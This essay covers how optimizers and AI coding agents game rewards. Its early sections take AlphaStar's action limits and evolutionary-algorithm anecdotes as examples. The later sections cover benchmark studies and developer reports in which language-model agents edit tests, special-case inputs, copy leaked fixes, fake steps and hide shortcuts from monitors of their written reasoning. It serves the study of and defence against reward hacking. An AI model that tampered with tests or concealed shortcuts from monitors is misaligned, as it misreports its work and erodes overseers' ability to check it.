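AlphaStar is a program by the company DeepMind that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players manage an economy and control up to hundreds of units. A player can win fights without a better strategy by giving orders much faster than a human could. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on the final version, explains that the game is designed around human limits and that removing them would change the nature of the game. DeepMind therefore limited how often AlphaStar could act.

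DeepMind (2019) initially trained the first public version of AlphaStar to imitate human games. In January 2019, it beat two of the world's top players. Critics objected that it had relied on speed. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, which links to a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, reports that it exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five-second periods and 1,500 for fractions of a second.

A comment in *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* points out that a limit on an average can permit such bursts. Suppose the limit is 300 actions in any minute. Five seconds at 1,000 actions per minute use about 83 of them, leaving 217 for the other 55 seconds, or about 237 per minute. Fights are often short, so a player can be extremely fast during them and unhurried the rest of the time.

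Human players often click needlessly, and Boing Boing reports Pietikäinen's theory that AlphaStar copied this habit and so forced DeepMind to relax the limits. Pietikäinen had no inside knowledge, and another comment in the same discussion quotes the critique's own phrase "pure speculation". The observation about bursts doesn't depend on this theory. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* finds the claim that AlphaStar won through superhuman speed and accuracy mostly correct, but warns that action counts are a poor measure. A fair comparison would also have to consider how accurate each click was, whether it mattered in combat, and how much effort a human spends moving the camera.

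DeepMind tightened the conditions for the next version, and lists a camera view and stronger limits on actions among the changes. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published that October, describes the new conditions as professionally approved. According to Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with 99.8% efficiency*, AlphaStar could now take at most 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds. That is 264 per minute, about a quarter of the rate in the reported bursts if both figures count the same kind of action. DeepMind's paper reports that AlphaStar's peak rates were substantially below those of humans.

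The version with the tighter limit still reached Grandmaster, the top league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* places it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, but below the very best. A limit over five seconds restricts bursts directly, so the new rule came much closer to what DeepMind cared about.

AlphaStar is thus weaker evidence for relocation than the criticism might suggest. The first limit allowed the bursts, and the reports don't show that AlphaStar turned to them because of it, since it might have used them anyway. The later history is at least as good an example of a restriction that worked once the designers measured the right quantity. Because the camera and other conditions also changed, comparing the two versions can't show how much the bursts contributed to the earlier wins.

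### Restrictions that were never in force

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, the family that includes evolution strategies. In one, Ecarlat and colleagues searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket.

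The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, which should have left the arm able only to push the box clumsily. The algorithm still found a way to grasp the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, brought the gripper closer, and swept quickly across the table so that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. It could then carry the box to many other places. Lehman and colleagues mention no later change to the gripper.

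The researchers had only removed the gripper's ability to move its own fingers. Grasping remained physically possible, so it was still in the permitted set, even if the researchers believed otherwise. The optimizer therefore didn't get around a ban, although people sometimes tell the story that way. Welding the fingers shut would have tested what the algorithm does when grasping is unavailable.

A restriction can also fail because it checks behaviour in the wrong place. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

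The test had used the same inputs each time, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria replaced them with random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

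The first two versions prohibited fast copying only during a test, so the organisms never had to give it up. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's simulation task exploited a similar gap by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Better enforcement was the remedy for both Ofria's organisms and the robot arm, but it would not have helped the publishers of Eurisko's war game, because players already obeyed the rules. The publishers would have had to foresee the next exploit or change what counted as winning.

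### What the collected cases can show

Some of the other stories in the collection describe faults that returned after a patch, and some describe faults that one patch ended.

| Experiment | Fault | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures bred to jump | Tall, motionless bodies scored well for height | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | Creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head fell over and swung their foot into the air |
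| Search for low-energy carbon structures | All the atoms occupied the same point | Physics model rules this out | Structures broke another physical law |
| Networks that learn which objects are poisonous | Food and poison alternated, so networks ignored what the objects were | Present them in random order | Problem solved |
| Robots in a video game | Robots wiggled up vertical walls | Close the loophole in the game engine | Robots walked around the walls |

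In the jumping experiment, the researcher changed the score, and in the carbon experiment, the physicists excluded some configurations. The fault returned in another form in both, so this can happen after a change to the reward as well as after a restriction on choices. The two successful patches each dealt with a narrow flaw. For instance, once the order of the objects was random, a network could no longer do well by reversing the previous answer and had to use information about the objects.

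Nobody can use such a table to estimate how often relocation happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 don't involve a loophole. People submitted results that surprised them, so they would not have submitted a restriction that worked at the first attempt. Eurisko and AlphaStar are famous for similar reasons.

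The reports may also leave out many relocations. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so a researcher who needed five patches may never mention the first four. Estimating how often relocation happens would require a record of every fault that a group of researchers patched, including the dull ones, and of whether each patch held. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey, but only of how often evolution surprises researchers.

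## Restrictions and penalties for coding agents

Coding agents let researchers study patches more systematically than collected anecdotes do. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs to complete a task. Its proxy reward usually comes from automated tests, which run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones.

The tests are often stored next to the code, where the agent can read and sometimes edit them. A developer can therefore restrict the agent by changing a file permission, or change the reward by subtracting points for tampering. In both cases the logs record every command, and a second set of tests that the agent can't access can approximate the true reward.

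### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by making tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes programming tasks from two existing collections and alters their tests to contradict the written description. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, an altered test might require 5, or two tests might require 4 and 5 respectively. The instructions tell agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent that passes every test has broken these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

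One collection has 349 repair tasks from real software projects, and the other has 103 self-contained puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong expected value.

The eight models in the study cheated in four ways. They changed the tests, altered how the program compared values, made a function give different answers on repeated calls, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude models changed the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated successfully. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Blocking one method should therefore affect some models much more than others.

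### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction not to modify the tests leaves the agent able to modify them, so it does not restrict the feasible set. The instruction works only if the model has learned to obey it, whereas an enforced limit, such as a file permission, works regardless of what the model has learned, as long as the limit has no gaps. The difference matters especially during training, when an agent that breaks the instruction and passes the tests earns the same reward as one that obeys and passes.

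Instructions can still have a large effect. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four wordings of the instructions, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. With the two loosest wordings, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest wording also told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not shape its code to pass the test. With that wording, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. The effect was smaller on the repair tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with strict wording and 66% with looser wording.

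Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in text games such as Wordle. They gave five models a simulated file system that contained the hidden solution and buggy game code. An explicit ban on hacking lowered its rate in all five models but did not eliminate it. Raising the stakes, for example by telling a model it would be replaced if it lost, made little difference.

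Zhong and colleagues also tried enforcing limits on agents in the repair tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. One likely reason is that tests give an honest programmer details missing from the description and a way to check the work.

Read-only tests were a compromise in which agents could see the tests, but the researchers undid any changes before scoring. Performance on the solvable tasks recovered, and agents could no longer cheat by editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. The other three cheating methods still worked, but the researchers don't report whether agents used them more often once editing the tests stopped working. The study therefore doesn't establish that cheating shifted to those methods.

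### An honest way to stop

In the main experiments, an agent that submitted a failing program received a report of the failed tests and had to continue. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the solvable repair tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

The researchers then let agents flag the task for a human and end the attempt. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the solvable tasks fell only slightly.

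This change enlarged the set of permitted choices. Without it, an agent that refused to cheat could only keep failing. A designer can therefore change behaviour by adding a missing good option as well as by removing bad ones.

The models had not been trained with a reward for flagging, and such a reward would be hard to set. Suppose an agent earns 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing them and f for flagging the task. If it has a 50% chance of cheating successfully on an impossible task, it will flag it only if f is above 0.5. But with f = 0.6, it will also flag any solvable task that it expects to pass less than 60% of the time, so the developer will lose honest attempts at the hardest tasks.

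### Hardening the environment

Unlike ImpossibleBench, where honest work cannot succeed, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with honest solutions, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An agent could also take shortcuts, such as using precomputed answers from a leftover file, or skipping a required step and inventing its result. A grader that the agent could not access recomputed the answers, and a rule-based check searched the logs for exploits. Correctness and exploitation were scored separately, so a run could be both correct and exploitative.

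In the baseline, the agent's workspace contained grading scripts and extra files, as is common practice. Thaman added four protective measures, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomize file names or add markers that differ between tasks | 5.2% | 20% |
| Verify that the agent performed each step | 4.4% | 32% |
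| Remove access to files the task doesn't require | 4.1% | 37% |
| Grade outside the workspace, with strict checks and protected files | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

The success rate was 83.2% without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that chance could easily explain. In one example, an agent based on o3 copied its answer from a leftover index file, but solved the task honestly after Thaman removed the file.

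Thaman reports the kinds of exploit only for all runs combined, where faked or skipped steps made up 31% and leaked information 24%. Without separate figures for the hardened environment, readers can't tell whether the remaining 0.8% were the same kinds of exploit as before or new ones.

The measures' separate effects suggest indirectly that agents often stopped cheating when they lost a shortcut, rather than switching to another. Individually, the measures cut the exploit rate by 1.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. These cuts add up to 8.5 points, more than the original rate of 6.5%, so the measures must have prevented some of the same exploits. If agents usually switched from a blocked exploit to an open one, each measure alone would achieve little, and all four together would achieve much more than the sum of their separate effects. The results show the opposite, although the overlap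 between the measures could hide some switching.

Cheating could also appear to fall if agents switched to an unfamiliar exploit, because the rules look for known signs of cheating. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but warns that future models may use strategies the rules don't cover.

The exploit rate also depended on how hard the task was to solve honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks while leaving the same shortcuts open. Successful honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be conclusive by itself. A model's clean record on easy tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave on hard ones.

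### Penalties for detected hacks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the reward on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. The agent has to use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. It writes its answer in one file, and code in a second file checks the answer. Because the agent can edit both files, it can rewrite the check or change the problem. The training reward depends mainly on whether the check passes.

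Only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, which was enough for several more models to learn to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in about 96% of its final attempts.

The researchers used that model to compare remedies. With a penalty p, an honest solution received a reward of 1, a detected hack 1 − p, and a failed check 0. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought the hacking rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Honest performance recovered and continued to improve during training. Hacking also fell on two ordinary coding benchmarks as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on one benchmark and from 14% to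 3% on the other.

Even the largest of these penalties leaves a reward of 0.25 for cheating, more than the agent gets for failing honestly. An agent that maximized this reward perfectly would still cheat on any problem it had less than a 25% chance of solving. With p = 0.25, it would cheat whenever its chance was below 75%.

Instructions had a worse side effect in this experiment. Adding a ban on tampering to the prompt during training reduced hacking faster than penalties did, but honest success fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder wording. A low hacking rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is doing the task.

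Removing the cheating examples before any training gave the best result. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems without cheating. This remedy gives the agent a better initial policy without changing the reward or the permitted choices. The initial policy is one of the places where Sutton and Barto would put advice about how to reach a goal.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checking code read-only, but they didn't compare this restriction with their penalties. Protecting that code alone would not have stopped every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check, but a smaller model changed the problem to fit an expression it could already compute.

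In this environment, every hack changes a protected part of a file, so a simple comparison with the original catches it. Detection is much harder in ordinary software. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor agents in ImpossibleBench, the monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. In some of the missed cases, the agent gave a plausible engineering reason for code that contradicted the description.

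Suppose a monitor detects a hack with probability d and then subtracts p from the reward. A successful hack earns

1 − dp

on average. With d = 0.6 and p = 1, that is 0.4, so cheating is still the best choice on any task that the agent would solve honestly less than 40% of the time. A penalty above about 1.67 makes the average negative. But this calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any hack. If it always catches one kind and always misses another, no penalty is large enough, because the agent can turn to the kind that the monitor misses. Penalties can therefore lead to relocation just as bans can.

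### A penalty that reached written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and they often mention their shortcuts there. Among models with visible reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploitative runs. A developer might be tempted to penalize any mention of a shortcut in this text.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did something similar by accident when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one Gemini training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

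The penalty in Countdown-Code depended on what the agent did to the files, so the agent could avoid it only by leaving the protected parts alone. A penalty on reasoning depends on what the agent writes about its behaviour, so the agent can avoid it by writing less. Such a penalty also makes the reasoning less useful for finding other problems. The incident was a single accident, not a controlled experiment, but the change is in the direction you would expect from the incentive.

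### How developers prepare training environments

Developers of large models use restrictions and changes to the reward together. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) both describe a common form of cheating in which an agent asked to fix a bug in a public project finds the published fix and copies it. To prevent this, both developers remove later versions from the project's history, delete leftover files that might reveal the answer, and restrict network access. In addition to these enforced limits, Xiaomi instructs its agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

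IQuest Research also checks some commands before they run and blocks those that match rules based on hacks it has already observed. The agent receives a message about the blocked command and can continue the task. These rules are a list of bans, so the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies to them.

For tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, IQuest Research creates a fresh environment that contains only the compiled program and its documentation. This resembles a list of allowed materials, and it leaves no original source code for the agent to find.

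Before training, Xiaomi had a separate agent try to cheat in the prepared environments. The agent found many ways to cheat that the developers had not seen in earlier training. The developers blocked these and ran the agent again, fixing the further weaknesses it found until it could no longer cheat in any environment. Xiaomi still kept auditing during training, because the model might discover shortcuts that the agent had missed.

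The developers also have to decide what to do with an attempt that cheated. Xiaomi's grader gives such an attempt zero reward. IQuest Research excludes confirmed cases from training and describes penalties for reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

Exclusion and zero reward have different effects. Both developers use a training method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. In simplified form, the method makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass by cheating, four pass honestly and eight fail. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of attempt is above or below the average.

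| Treatment of cheating | Cheating attempts | Honest passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Zero reward | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Exclusion | No update | +0.67 | −0.33 |

If cheating attempts are excluded from training, the model gets no reward for them but also no direct signal to avoid them, much as the masked agents in μRTS got none about forbidden actions. If cheating attempts instead receive zero reward, training discourages them as strongly as failed attempts.

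Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be 500 per step. The figure includes only hacks that the grader confirmed. Xiaomi describes no comparable run without the defences, so the result can't show how much each measure contributed. IQuest Research gives no hacking rates with its description of these measures.

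Xiaomi also describes a milder problem that file cleaning and network limits cannot solve. In a training run on coding tasks without a grader for code quality, the model increasingly wrote code that was more likely to pass the tests but harder to maintain. It suppressed errors, relaxed checks and added features in case a test required them. In another run, a grader compared the quality of passing solutions and shifted credit towards the better ones, and the model tended to make smaller and more precise changes. The poor code was still in the permitted set and the tests had been rewarding it, so Xiaomi changed the reward.

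### Repairing the tests repeatedly

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of successive patches. They first told three models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. Across 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, the models succeeded on 409, or 22%. Some tasks had several unrelated loopholes, so closing one would have left others open.

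The repair method first moves the tests to a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished output. An attacking agent then reads the tests and looks for a way to cheat, and another agent fixes any weakness the attacker finds. The attacker tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

In one task, the agent had to correct a calculation in an astronomy program. The attacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the repair, the attacker disabled a tool that the tests relied on, and when the repairer supplied a new tool, it overwrote that one too. In later attacks, it made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. This is a clear case of relocation, since the attacker found another route each time a repair closed one. But Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the ones that made the repairs, failed in all three attempts to attack the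 final version.

The researchers measured the same process on 102 tasks. The table gives success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5. The one-time repair used up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance.

| Version of the tests | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
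| Isolated, one-time repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Isolated, 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Isolated, 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Isolated, 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Despite relocation, every stage of repair left fewer usable loopholes than the last. Two rounds of attack and repair also worked better than one repair based on a larger collection of attacks, because the second round could target weaknesses that remained after the first. But progress slowed, and after 15 rounds an attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in most attempts. The attackers were models told to cheat, so their success rates measure how exploitable the tests are, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them. Zeng and colleagues leave training agents in the repaired environments to future work.

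A repair can also reject honest work. The researchers therefore reviewed each repair, ran known honest solutions against it and had a new agent attempt the task from scratch. Without these checks, the success rate of attacks with access to the tests fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed after a repair, but the new agent's honest solution failed because it needed a file missing from the list of permitted outputs. The repairer then added the file and kept the new protections.
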